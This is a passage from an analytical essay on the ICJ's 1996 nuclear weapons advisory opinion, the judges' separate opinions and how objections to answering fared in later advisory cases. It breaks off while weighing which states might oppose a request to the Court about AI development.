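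There is not much evidence that the opinion helped the talks either. Alan Cranston, a former US senator who campaigned for abolition, listed it among his reasons for hope in the same issue, but the editor called the ruling "complicated and inconclusive". South Africa, New Zealand and Chile cited it, but they already favoured disarmament. No government in the 1996 talks is known to have changed its negotiating position and given the opinion as its reason, which would be a clearer sign of influence.

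Measuring the opinion's effect properly would require knowing how the same negotiations would have gone if the Court had refused the request. The United States and Britain might have been readier to discuss disarmament at Geneva without a ruling that their opponents could quote at them. The nuclear-weapon states might also have promised less in 2000. Such small effects could have occurred without showing up in speeches or votes. The larger harms that the objectors predicted would have been easier to see, and there is no sign of them in the CTBT negotiations. But these events don't show how the nuclear-armed states would have reacted if the Court had told them that they could never use their weapons, even to survive.

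## Whether the Court's incomplete answer proved the objectors right

Because the Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, the objecting states could argue that it had taken on a question it could not answer and had failed at the part that mattered most. The strength of this argument depends on why the Court failed there and how much else it had answered.

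### The six findings

In paragraph 105 of its opinion, the International Court of Justice divided its reply to the Assembly into six lettered findings, and its fourteen participating judges voted on each separately.

| Finding | What the Court found | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No treaty or custom contains a comprehensive and universal ban on their threat or use as such | 11 to 3 |
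| C | A nuclear threat or use is unlawful if it violates the Charter's ban on force and fails to meet all the requirements of self-defence | Unanimous |
| D | It should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties that deal expressly with nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| E | It would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's very survival at stake | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote in favour |
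| F | States must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion | Unanimous |

Counting the findings makes the reply look more complete than it was. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, Guillaume (1996) agreed with finding A but thought it of no interest to the Assembly, because the Court itself had held that a weapon is illegal only if some rule prohibits it. The nuclear-armed states had not disputed that the law described in findings C and D limited what they could do. Finding F concerns negotiations, which the Assembly had not asked about.

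The Assembly did learn from finding B that, despite its own earlier declarations, eleven judges had concluded that there was no general ban on nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted one would have to negotiate it.

Finding E came closest to answering the question but, read strictly, left it open, because the Court established neither that some use would be lawful nor that every use would be unlawful.

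Although the vote on E was tied, probably ten of the fourteen judges agreed that using nuclear weapons would at least generally be unlawful. Seven voted for E. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against it, but they had also voted against B, and they thought the Court should have gone further towards finding such use illegal. The judges had to vote on both halves of E together, as Shahabuddeen complained in the dissent that the International Court of Justice (1996) published with its opinion.

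### Missing facts and missing law

Before reaching finding E, the Court compared two positions on whether any nuclear strike could comply with humanitarian law. Britain and the United States argued that some could. Britain gave the examples of low-yield weapons fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in thinly populated areas. Other states replied that no strike could comply, because nobody can confine the blast, heat and radiation to a military target.

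The Court endorsed neither position. In paragraph 94 it wrote that no state defending limited nuclear strikes had said precisely when one would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court therefore lacked "a sufficient basis" for judging these states' view. In paragraph 95 it called the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but said it lacked "sufficient elements" to be certain that every use would violate that law.

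Paragraph 96 is about law rather than evidence. The Court said there that it could not lose sight of every state's right to survival, or ignore the policy of deterrence, which a considerable part of the international community had followed for years. It also noted the reservations that some nuclear-weapon states had attached to their promises not to use the weapons. In paragraph 97, it said it could not decide about extreme self-defence because of the present state of international law and "the elements of fact at its disposal".

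This is hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier assurance that it would not necessarily need scenarios. The precise circumstances that would justify a strike are a scenario, and whether a small nuclear strike would lead to larger ones is the kind of strategic question the Court had hoped to avoid. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996) argues that it was inconsistent to reject the objections and then cite uncertain law and facts as a reason for not deciding the main issue. The criticism is fair with regard to the facts, and Britain and the United States were right to warn that the facts would matter.

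But those governments were partly responsible for the problem. They told the Court that nobody could judge a nuclear strike without knowing the circumstances, and that some strikes would be lawful. A government that is sure some strikes would be lawful should be able to describe one, including the attack that provoked it and why no other weapon would do. Britain offered two kinds of target.

Missing facts also do not explain the whole failure. Suppose a state is about to lose a war for its survival. It could fire a small nuclear weapon at the invader's fleet, far from land, or it could destroy the invader's capital. A judge with every fact on Britain's list could probably decide whether the strike on the fleet was lawful, and might well find that it was if few civilians were nearby and nothing else could stop the invasion. Judging the attack on the capital requires hardly any of those facts.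 An attack aimed at the city's residents violates the law of armed conflict, and the only question left is whether a state may violate that law to save itself, which the weapon's yield and the wind direction would not help answer.

So the Court lacked facts about strikes like the one on the fleet and a rule about strikes like the one on the capital, and in paragraph 97 it treated the two problems as one. Britain had foreseen only the lack of facts. It argued that existing rules give different results in different circumstances, which assumes that they give a result once a judge knows the circumstances.

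France's objection that the Court would be making law came closer to being proved right, since France had suggested that the law contained a gap. But France expected the Court to fill the gap with a rule of its own, and the Court said only that it could not find the answer.

In paragraph 19 the Court had distinguished refusing to answer from being unable to answer completely "under the constraints placed upon it as a judicial organ". The judges knew how the opinion ended when they issued it, so they probably wrote this reservation with paragraph 97 in mind. It is still sensible, because a court that had to be sure of a complete answer before accepting a request would have to decide the whole case first. The judges voted on everything at the end, so they could still have declined once they saw that their answer would be incomplete. But they would then have had to withhold the conclusions they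 had already reached, including the eleven-to-three finding that there was no general ban.

### Judge Oda's vote to decline

Shigeru Oda, a Japanese judge, would have accepted that consequence. He thought the Court should have declined to answer for reasons of "judicial propriety and economy", and he began with the history that the majority had refused to consider.

According to Oda, the sponsors wanted the Court to endorse their axiom that nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance, not to advise them on the question. He said no UN body had ever made such a request. He traced the wording to a draft treaty that India had brought to the Assembly every year since 1982, in which states would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons "under any circumstances". The Assembly kept asking the negotiators in Geneva to work on the draft, but they never started. In his account, a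 few campaigning groups and the governments they had persuaded then turned to the Court for a breakthrough.

Oda's voting tables support his claim that the request lacked broad backing. The first resolution on India's treaty, in 1982, received 117 votes, while the 1994 request received 78. Evidently many governments that were willing to call for a treaty did not want to involve the Court.

He also criticized the drafting. Earlier resolutions had referred to the "use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, but the request referred to their "threat or use". He wrote that some governments might have thought merely possessing or producing the weapons was a threat, and that nobody in the Assembly had discussed what the word meant. This is a reasonable criticism of the sponsors but a weaker reason for refusing the request, because judges interpret unclear words all the time and the Court held that,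 under the Charter, if a use of force is illegal, threatening it is illegal too.

In most of his dissent, Oda argued that nothing in 1994 required an answer. The NPT was about to be extended, and in early 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states promised not to use their weapons against states without them, so there was little risk of nuclear war as long as they kept their word. On the day it adopted the request, the Assembly also asked for negotiations on a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons and called for their eventual elimination. Oda found this contradictory and called the request "a caricature of the advisory procedure".

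The promises covered less than Oda implied. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* quotes the American version, which made an exception for an attack by a non-nuclear state allied with a nuclear one. Schwebel also observed that the promises did not rule out using nuclear weapons against another nuclear power or a state outside the NPT. Higgins added that some states known to have nuclear weapons had stayed out of that treaty, and Oda's argument did not cover them.

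The supposed contradiction, which Schwebel also saw in the Assembly's 1961 declaration, could equally be a reason to ask the Court whether a ban already existed.

The result also counts against Oda's claim that the sponsors had only asked for an endorsement. They may have wanted one, but he and ten other judges voted for finding B, that there was no comprehensive ban. He also wrote that no delegate had made a positive argument for the request, although he had just quoted Malaysia's argument that an opinion could supply "the legal and moral parameters" within which disarmament might succeed.

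Oda was more persuasive about the Court's record. He replied to the majority that the Court had never used its discretion to refuse a request because it had never received one that deserved refusal. Of the twenty advisory opinions it had given, he counted only one on a legal question of a general nature, the 1951 opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, and that request had arisen from a practical problem. Some states had attached conditions to their acceptance of the treaty and others had objected, which left it unclear whether the states making the conditions were parties. On this view, the Court's unbroken record of answering is little guide to how it should treat a request with no dispute or practical problem behind it.

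That is a better argument than Britain's four categories, because it explains why the precedents might not apply without treating them as a complete list. But it does not establish a rule against general questions, and the Statute contains none. Oda also thought the Eastern Carelia case, one of the objectors' own precedents, was irrelevant because it had depended on whether a state consented to have its dispute considered.

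By "economy" he meant the Court's time and role. He warned that if the Court answered this request, it could receive any number of general questions about the law of the sea, human rights or the environment, and might become "a consultative or even a legislative organ" instead of a court that settles disputes. The danger is real, but the Assembly offers some protection, since a question reaches the Court only if a majority of the governments voting want to ask it.

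Oda nevertheless voted on every finding, because judges may not abstain, and supported all of them except E. He wrote that the opinion's "equivocations" proved that the Court should have declined the request from the outset, and he feared for the Court's credibility.

### The judges who wanted an answer

None of the other thirteen judges voted with Oda, but Guillaume had considered declining the request. He wrote that the Court could have thought about doing so because the request had started with a private campaign, whose supporters had sent the judges thousands of letters. He wondered whether the question was still really the Assembly's own. In the end he trusted that governments could resist pressure groups, and he noted that no state before the Court had asked it to dismiss the request on that ground. Britain had described the campaign at length but had not said that the resolution was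 not really the Assembly's.

Ferrari Bravo (1996), in *Declaration of Judge Ferrari Bravo*, took the opposite view. He thought the Court must "spare no pains" to answer the UN's principal organs as well as it could, especially when an answer might help end a deadlock of more than fifty years. A duty to answer as well as it could allows for an imperfect answer.

The Russian judge gave the best defence of leaving the answer incomplete. Lawyers have long argued over whether a court may declare a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", meaning that the law provides no answer. Vereshchetin (1996), in *Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin*, pointed out that the argument was mostly about lawsuits, in which a judge has to decide who wins, and that a court giving advice has no such duty. He wrote that if the law has a gap, the Court should say so without trying to fill it, and he called the reply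 to the Assembly "unequivocal, albeit non-exhaustive".

Vereshchetin accepted that the Court might plausibly have deduced a complete ban from the general rules. He gave three reasons, beyond those in the opinion, why it should not:

- The states that urged the Court to be brave had also insisted that it should not legislate.
- States had banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty, which suggested how they meant to deal with nuclear ones.
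- A rule deduced by judges might have little authority while states were so deeply divided.

He also quoted the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who generally opposed declarations of *non liquet* but thought that apparent indecision could be a better guide than "a deceptive clarity". Lauterpacht's point is a good answer to Oda if the law really did not settle the question. The President, Bedjaoui, evidently thought it did not, since he wrote that the Court could not say what the law did not say.

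Several dissenting judges denied that the Court's incomplete answer proved the objectors right. Shahabuddeen rejected both of the Court's reasons for not answering fully, writing that the current state of the law and the available facts "permitted the Court to answer one way or another". *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* argued that once the Court had found no compelling reason to refuse the request, it should have done its job and determined the question. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* stressed the importance of clarifying the law and maintained that it already prohibited the weapons in all circumstances. These opinions would not have comforted the objecting states, because all three judges thought the Court had said too little.

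Higgins made the fullest case that the law was sufficient. She accepted that nobody had explained convincingly when a state might need a small, precise nuclear weapon. But the Court had also blamed the state of the law, and she could not see why, since self-defence and humanitarian law are both well developed. Their principles are broad and sometimes conflict, and she thought it was the judge's task to work out which one prevails. In her view, the Court had instead listed the rules of humanitarian law and announced that nuclear weapons would "generally" violate them, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what "generally" meant.

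She sketched the missing steps herself. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target alone is unlawful. If it can be, the attack must still be proportionate. If the attack would kill civilians on a vast scale, she thought the military advantage would have to concern the survival of a state, or the need to spare its people vast and severe suffering, and there would have to be no other way to destroy the target. Guillaume would have said much the same in a single sentence stating that nuclear weapons are compatible with the law of armed conflict only in certain extreme cases.

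Either answer would have been conditional, and neither would have required the Court to imagine a particular war. This seriously weakens the argument that the Court's incomplete answer proved the hypothetical-question objection. Two judges who did not want to declare every use illegal found they could say more than the Court did with the same facts.

Higgins also concluded that the Court had declined to answer a question nobody had put to it. She read the passage on survival as leaving open whether a state in extreme danger might lawfully violate humanitarian law, which was more than the nuclear-armed states had claimed. According to Guillaume, all the states had treated the right of self-defence as independent of the rules on how to fight. Lyell had told the Court that survival could justify heavy civilian losses under the proportionality rule, but he did not say that it could excuse breaking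 the rule.

If she was right, the Court itself caused much of the incompleteness. The Assembly's words "in any circumstance" were wide enough to include a state fighting for survival. But the Court could have said only that such a state remains bound by humanitarian law, as everyone who appeared before it had accepted.

Schwebel, the Court's American Vice-President, gave the objecting states more support. He had voted to answer, and he thought the opinion mostly avoided confusing "the international law we have with the international law we need". But he disagreed "profoundly" with its ultimate holding. He wrote that if the Court was going to reach that holding, it would have done better to use its discretion and give no opinion. Unlike Oda, he did not think the request itself deserved a refusal.

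### An answer that people read in opposite ways

Oda's worry about equivocation was justified in one respect, because informed readers disagreed about what the Court had decided. Hunt, an American lawyer, began a law review article by saying that the Court had "banned the bomb" and that its answer to the Assembly's question was no. That reading is hard to reconcile with finding B or with the Court's doubt about extreme self-defence.

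Guillaume, who voted against finding E, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same text. He reasoned from the *Lotus* principle that if the law is silent about a state fighting for survival, the state is free to act as it chooses, so the Court had implicitly recognised that nuclear deterrence was lawful. Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the finding, rejected that inference. A commentary from IPPNW (2023), the physicians' group that had helped to start the World Court Project, quotes his insistence that the Court's inability to decide had not "opened the door" to recognising the weapons as legal.

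Legal scholars have tended to separate what the judges agreed on from what divided them. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* contrasts the common ground among all the judges with a narrow majority that arguably made the law seem more uncertain. That is the fairest way to read the votes, although the nuclear-armed states had already accepted most of the law on which the judges agreed. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, an appraisal published by the Red Cross, is closer to the American position. It approves of the Court's refusal to answer the WHO and notes that only seven of the fourteen judges supported the Court's ultimate advice to the Assembly.

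Musto and Tzanakopoulos (2020) looked at how the Court has handled discrimination, decolonisation, nuclear disarmament and the environment, and concluded that it is "cautiously (and often reluctantly) progressive". The nuclear opinion fits that description, because the Court went further than the nuclear-armed states wanted when it found their weapons generally unlawful, but did not rule on the case their policies depended on. If the Court had refused to answer, it would have avoided the criticism from both sides, but no court would have tested the Assembly's repeated claim that the weapons were already illegal.

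## How the same objections fared in later advisory cases

By May 2026 the Court had answered nine more requests for advisory opinions and refused none. Two were narrow questions about individuals, one on the legal immunity of a UN human rights expert (1999) and one on a former employee's complaint against a UN agency (2012). The other seven concerned larger matters, and those who wanted the Court to decline often reused arguments from 1995. The judges usually replied by quoting the 1996 opinion. The table compares six of the seven.

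| Opinion | Objections from 1995 that returned | Paragraphs that answered them | Use of the 1996 opinion in the reply | Vote on answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, July 2004 | Abstract question, political question, harm to talks, missing facts, no use | 36–41, 51–62 | Quoted or cited on all but missing facts | 14 to 1 |
| Kosovo's declaration of independence, July 2010 | Political question, sponsor's motives, no use, harmful consequences | 26–27, 32–35 | Quoted or cited on all four | 9 to 5 |
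| Chagos Archipelago, February 2019 | Missing facts, no use | 69–78 | Quoted on usefulness | 12 to 2 |
| Israel's policies in the occupied territory, July 2024 | No use, harm to talks, missing facts | 36–40, 44 onwards | Quoted on usefulness and on talks | 14 to 1 |
| Climate change, July 2025 | Law-making | 48 | Quoted | Unanimous |
| Right to strike, May 2026 | Harm to talks | 34–35 | Indirect, through the 2024 opinion | Unanimous |

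The seventh, from October 2025, was about Israel's duties towards UN agencies, other organisations and states working in the occupied territory. The judges agreed unanimously to answer. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) cites that opinion as authority for the rule that only compelling reasons justify refusing to answer.

In these opinions the Court usually attributes objections to "some participants" without naming them, though it named Israel in the 2004 case. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Israel also submitted a short paper in July 2023 that urged the Court to reject the request that led to the 2024 opinion and did not address the claims against Israel. In the Chagos case, CGLJ's *ICJ* (2019) identifies the United Kingdom as the state that repeatedly challenged the Court's power to answer.

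### Harm to negotiations

In 2004 some participants raised an objection similar to the earlier warning about disarmament talks. They said that an opinion on the wall could undermine the Roadmap, a peace plan with phased obligations for Israel and the Palestinians. The International Court of Justice replied that it had considered such arguments several times before. It quoted its 1996 passage on disarmament, noted that participants disagreed about the likely effect on peace talks, and found no compelling reason to refuse to give an opinion.

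In the 2024 case, the talks at issue were the ones held under the Oslo accords of 1993 and 1995. Some participants feared that an opinion would deepen the disagreement between the two sides. Others argued that an opinion was all the more necessary because the talks had been stalled for years. According to the text published by the United Nations, the Court called the effect on negotiations "a matter of conjecture" and said it "cannot speculate about the effects of its opinion".

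The most recent example is a request from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency run jointly by governments, employers and workers. Its governing body asked the International Court of Justice whether a 1948 convention on trade unions protects the right to strike. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* reports that the ILO had failed for eleven years to settle the matter internally, and that the Employers' Group and several member states opposed going to the Court. One participant argued that an opinion would endanger dialogue between employers and workers. The Court answered that the ILO's members had already made sustained efforts to resolve the dispute, and that "in any event" it was not for the Court to speculate about the effects of an opinion.

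The Court has become less willing to consider predictions that giving an opinion would do harm. In 1996 it left open the possibility that a government with better evidence could persuade it. In the Kosovo case it said that it could not substitute its own view of the likely consequences, "in particular" where it had no basis for one. By 2026 it was saying that such forecasts were not its job. A government with strong evidence of harm would now first have to persuade the judges to consider that evidence.

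The judges have good reason to be wary of speculating, but it goes too far to say that they cannot do it. When one state sues another, the Court can order temporary measures if it finds a real risk of irreparable harm before judgment. Assessing that risk requires a prediction, though a much easier one than how dozens of governments will react to an opinion.

### Usefulness and motives

Since 1996 the Court has four times dismissed the objection that the General Assembly does not need an opinion, each time quoting the same passage on the Assembly's right to decide whether an opinion would be useful. Some of the arguments behind the objection were weaker than others.

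In 2004 objectors said an opinion was unnecessary because the Assembly had already declared Israel's wall illegal and demanded that Israel stop building it and take it down. France had argued similarly in 1995, citing the Assembly's repeated declarations against nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice deferred to the Assembly on whether an opinion would be useful, but added that the Assembly had not yet determined all the possible consequences of its resolution and could draw conclusions from the Court's findings. The Court was still making a check similar to the one it had made in the Western Sahara case.

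Serbia was the only sponsor of the request about Kosovo, and it told the Assembly that a vote against would deny countries the right to seek "judicial recourse" through the UN. Some participants took this as proof that the request served one state. They also objected that the resolution gave no purpose for the opinion. In the International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), the judges agreed that advisory proceedings are not a form of recourse for states. But they said this was why the motives of individual sponsors did not matter, since the opinion goes to the Assembly. They also rejected the complaint about purpose, though unlike six years earlier, they did not identify a purpose themselves.

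The Chagos case concerned islands that Britain had separated from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Some participants raised a more specific objection, that the Assembly had not been actively engaged in the decolonisation of Mauritius since 1968, when it took the country off its list of territories to monitor, and had never put the islands on the list. Others said the Assembly had remained active. Under the approach of the 1975 Western Sahara opinion, the judges might have had to decide who was right. In the International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019), they left the matter to the Assembly. They cited the Western Sahara opinion only for its statement that the Court does not decide how much impact an opinion will have.

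The Kosovo case also produced a new version of the argument that the subject was political. Some participants said that international law does not regulate declarations of independence, so the question was not a legal one. The judges replied that they could assess the declaration under international law. They then found that general international law did not prohibit it, a conclusion close to the objectors' premise.

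### Missing facts

In 2004 Israel argued that the judges could not assess the wall without first examining the security threat it was meant to counter, how well it worked, and how it affected the Palestinians. Israel alone held much of this information and had chosen not to discuss the merits, so it argued that the Court would have to speculate about essential facts.

The International Court of Justice used a test from the Western Sahara case, which was whether it had enough evidence to reach a judicial conclusion on any disputed facts it needed to settle. The Court thought it did. The UN Secretary-General had sent a large dossier on the wall's route and its humanitarian and economic effects, including reports by UN investigators who had visited the area. Israel's written statement discussed its security concerns and came with annexes, and other Israeli government documents were public.

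If the Court had accepted Israel's argument, a government could have blocked a request by keeping its evidence to itself. But missing evidence is a problem when it might help the state withholding it. Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge who cast the only vote against answering, thought the Court knew too little about the attacks on Israel to judge whether the wall was a lawful response, though he did not claim that it was.

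In the Chagos proceedings, some participants objected that the facts were too complex and disputed for an advisory opinion. The International Court of Justice rejected this objection because it had enough evidence, including written statements from 31 states and the African Union, and British government records from the 1960s about the separation of the islands.

Neither reply answers the strongest objection of 1995, that the question was hypothetical. The wall and the separation of the islands were real events, but a dossier from the Secretary-General could not have supplied the facts of a nuclear strike that had not happened.

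The related complaint about abstract questions has almost disappeared. Some participants raised it in 2004 to challenge the Court's jurisdiction. The judges repeated their 1996 answer and added that the question now before them was not abstract anyway.

### The climate opinion

On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions caused by human activity. It also asked what legal consequences follow for states whose actions or failures to act have caused significant harm to the climate.

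This request resembles the nuclear one most closely. It concerned the conduct of every state, arose from no particular dispute, and dealt with dangers that lie partly in the future. It also came during treaty negotiations, because the members of the UN climate convention meet every year and those in the 2015 Paris Agreement must keep submitting new national plans. A government could have raised nearly every objection from 1995 against it.

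Hardly any government raised the same objections again. The Court's opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), mentions only one objection in the passage on its discretion to decline a request. A single participant, which the judges did not name, was concerned that the Court would go beyond its judicial role and legislate. The Court answered in one paragraph by quoting its 1996 reply to the same objection, then decided unanimously to give the opinion.

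All six states that had asked the Court to decline the nuclear question took part in the climate case. Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States filed written comments, Germany spoke at the hearings, and Finland spoke jointly with the other Nordic countries. Only one participant raised the concern about legislating, so at most one of these six did. The others apparently raised nothing that the judges thought they had to answer before accepting the request.

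#### Why so few objected

The way the Assembly adopted the request is part of the explanation. It had 132 co-sponsors and passed without a vote, so a government that had let it through in New York would have looked inconsistent asking the Court to refuse it. The United States, which was among those with doubts, did not call for a vote, but it told the Assembly in March 2023 that court proceedings would probably sharpen disagreements and would not help diplomacy. That is close to what it had said about disarmament in 1995.

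The judges said in their reasons for answering that the request's co-sponsorship and its adoption without a vote underscored states' interest in it. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 16 of the 1996 opinion, in which the Court said it would disregard the distribution of votes. Broad support now seems able to count in a request's favour, although narrow support does not count against it. This may matter little in practice, because the Court would have had no compelling reason to refuse even without the consensus.

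Careful drafting also helped the climate request. France had complained in 1995 that the nuclear question identified no treaty, rule or branch of law. The climate request began by citing the UN Charter, two human rights covenants, the climate convention, the Paris Agreement and the Convention on the Law of the Sea, among others, along with principles such as the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It then asked what obligations states had. A court can answer that fairly completely by setting out the rules, whereas the nuclear question asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever permitted.

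The judges also had an agreed account of the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body with 195 member countries, reviews thousands of papers, and government representatives approve its summaries line by line. The Court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science, and in November 2024 it met a group of IPCC authors to better understand their findings. Governments had already accepted the main facts through the IPCC, whereas the judges in the nuclear case had only rival accounts of what a strike might do.

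Some of those facts were about the future. The Court had written in 1996 that it would not necessarily have to write "scenarios". In 2025 it cited scenarios from the IPCC, which estimated that by the end of the century the world will have warmed by 1.4°C if emissions are very low and by 4.4°C if they are very high. The judges did not have to decide which scenario would occur, since states have a duty to limit the damage in both. This reasoning is the best answer so far to the hypothetical-question objection, but it works only when experts broadly agree about the danger and the rule does not depend on exactly how events turn out.

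#### How the Court handled a very broad question

Participants disagreed about the scope of the questions, and the judges read them broadly. They considered all acts and omissions of states that lead to harmful emissions, including the production as well as the use of fossil fuels, and the conduct of private actors under a state's control. They set no territorial limit. Because the Assembly had asked about obligations "under international law", they considered all of international law, not only the instruments it had listed. They thought this breadth was "particularly apt" for a problem of this size.

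According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, the Court kept its task manageable by considering only existing obligations and declining to rule on the responsibility of any particular state or group of states. It said that a state may owe compensation if the causal link between its wrongful act and the damage is direct enough, but it did not say that any state owed it. It also said that nobody can determine in the abstract which kind of reparation is right. The opinion gave general rules and left their application to later cases, a middle course that Britain had left out of its 1995 argument.

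The objection about negotiations returned in the climate case as an argument about which law applied. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), some high-emitting countries maintained that the climate treaties took precedence in defining states' obligations. If the Court had agreed, it would still have given an opinion, but governments would have owed little beyond what they had already negotiated. The judges instead held that the climate treaties do not generally exclude other rules. In 1995, Germany had made a similar argument about respecting the treaty process, but as a reason for the Court to give no opinion.

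The change of tactics was probably sensible. A state gains nothing if it asks the Court to refuse to give an opinion and loses, but it may get an answer it can accept by arguing for a narrow reading of the law. Britain, France and the United States had made both arguments in the nuclear case, and they did better with the second, since eleven judges agreed that no comprehensive ban existed.

Nobody seems to have objected to the role of campaigners either. Law students from Pacific island countries began the push for the climate opinion in 2019, much as the World Court Project had promoted the nuclear request. Guillaume had seen that project's campaign as a possible reason to refuse the request. Cynthia Houniuhi, a member of the students' group, addressed the judges at the climate hearings as part of the delegation of Vanuatu and a group of Melanesian states.

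The judges accepted that the request involved "more than a legal problem" and called climate change an existential problem of planetary proportions, but they did not conclude that it was too large or too political for a court. They said international law had an important but limited part in solving it, and that they could answer only the legal questions put to them.

The unanimous vote shows that the judges will answer a broad question about dangerous conduct while governments are negotiating, at least when almost nobody asks them to refuse. But it leaves open how they would have responded to determined opposition from the largest emitters. The contested cases about Israel and the Chagos suggest that a majority would still have answered, though perhaps with some dissents.

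### The votes against answering

Since Oda's vote in 1996, judges have cast nine votes against answering, all in the four contested cases between 2004 and 2024. The Court voted fourteen to one to answer in the wall case (International Court of Justice, 2004), and the 2024 vote was the same. International Law Blog's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences of the Separation* (2019) notes that twelve of the fourteen judges in the Chagos case voted to comply with the request. The Kosovo vote was the closest, at nine to five.

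The five dissenters in that case were Tomka, Koroma, Keith, Bennouna and Skotnikov. Several of them objected that the Assembly was asking about a matter the Security Council had been handling for more than ten years, and that the answer depended partly on what one of the Council's own resolutions meant. This was a stronger form of Britain's argument in 1995 that the important work on nuclear weapons was happening elsewhere. The International Court of Justice dismissed the complaint about the request's purpose in a few lines, but called this objection "an important issue". It concluded that it could answer the request because the Assembly had a "legitimate interest" in the answer, even if that answer depended partly on a Council decision.

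That phrase may give the Court a narrow ground for refusing a request. If the Assembly's legitimate interest was a reason to answer, the Court could in theory find that the Assembly had none. But the Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost anything, and the judges repeated the phrase in 2024 when they rejected an argument that an opinion would interfere with the Council's work.

The Court cannot settle a dispute between states without their consent. In the Chagos case, the two dissenters, Tomka and Donoghue, thought the Assembly's request was a way around Britain's refusal to let the Court decide its dispute with Mauritius. Sebutinde, the only judge to vote against answering in 2024, raised a similar point about Israel. She also thought the Court lacked balanced information and that an opinion could disrupt the framework for negotiations. Hers is the only one of the nine votes that clearly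 supports the old warning that an opinion could harm talks.

Consent is also the only ground that the Court has expressly recognised as a compelling reason to refuse an opinion. In its Chagos opinion, quoting the Western Sahara case, it said such a reason would exist if replying had the effect of "circumventing" the principle that states must agree to judicial settlement. It repeated this in 2024. Both times it found that the request belonged to a wider matter of concern to the UN, decolonisation in Chagos and the question of Palestine in 2024, so the principle did not prevent an answer. Critics can fairly ask what request would fail that test, since most serious disputes between states touch on something the Assembly has debated.

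The Court has implied that a serious enough lack of information could be a second ground for refusing to give an opinion. In 2004 it said that it had no lack of information "such as to constitute a compelling reason" to refuse. It also explained the refusal in the Eastern Carelia case partly by a lack of information.

An objection based on consent would have been little help to the states that objected in 1995, because they complained that the nuclear question arose from no particular dispute. The later objectors complained that the Assembly was bringing a dispute to the Court without the consent of a state involved in it. Both complaints have failed, but only the second has won judges' votes in more than one case. It hardly applies to a general question about the obligations of all states. Tomka, who had voted against answering in 2010 and 2019, voted to answer the climate request. He also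 voted to answer the ILO's question about the right to strike, although he disagreed with the majority about the answer.

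## Which states would object to a question about AI development, and on what grounds

No government, UN body or campaign is known to have proposed that the General Assembly ask the Court about AI. The closest thing to a proposal is an academic paper. *Autonomous weapons* starts from the Court's 1996 finding that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons, and argues that the Court will one day have to rule on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The paper only predicts a ruling, and it doesn't address AI development in general.

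People who want international limits on AI have mostly asked for treaties. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would bar its parties from developing AI far more capable than people.

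In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) ask what obligations international law already places on states to regulate AI development. This comes closer to a request for an advisory opinion, and the question could go to the Court with little rewriting. They conclude that states must act even when the risk of human extinction is uncertain.

No request for an opinion on AI development has been made, so no government has said whether it would want the Court to decline it. Any list of likely objectors is a guess based on how governments have voted on related resolutions and what they have said about the UN's authority over AI.

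### How six states voted on military AI

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on three relevant texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The first demanded human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The second arranged informal talks in Geneva on military AI. The third urged members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The CCW is a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects.

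| State | Nuclear command (118 to 9, 44 abstaining) | Military AI (167 to 5, 5 abstaining) | Autonomous weapons (164 to 6, 7 abstaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | In favour or not voting | In favour or not voting |
| France | Against | In favour or not voting | In favour or not voting |
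| China | Not against | In favour or not voting | Abstained |
| India | Not against | In favour or not voting | In favour or not voting |

The UN's summary lists every state that voted against a text, but not the 44 that abstained on the one on nuclear command. China and India may have abstained.

Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against all three. Israel is the most likely of these states to object at the Court, because it has already urged the judges to refuse two requests about its own conduct.

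### The likely objectors

**The United States** would almost certainly ask the Court to refuse. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the Assembly that his government rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

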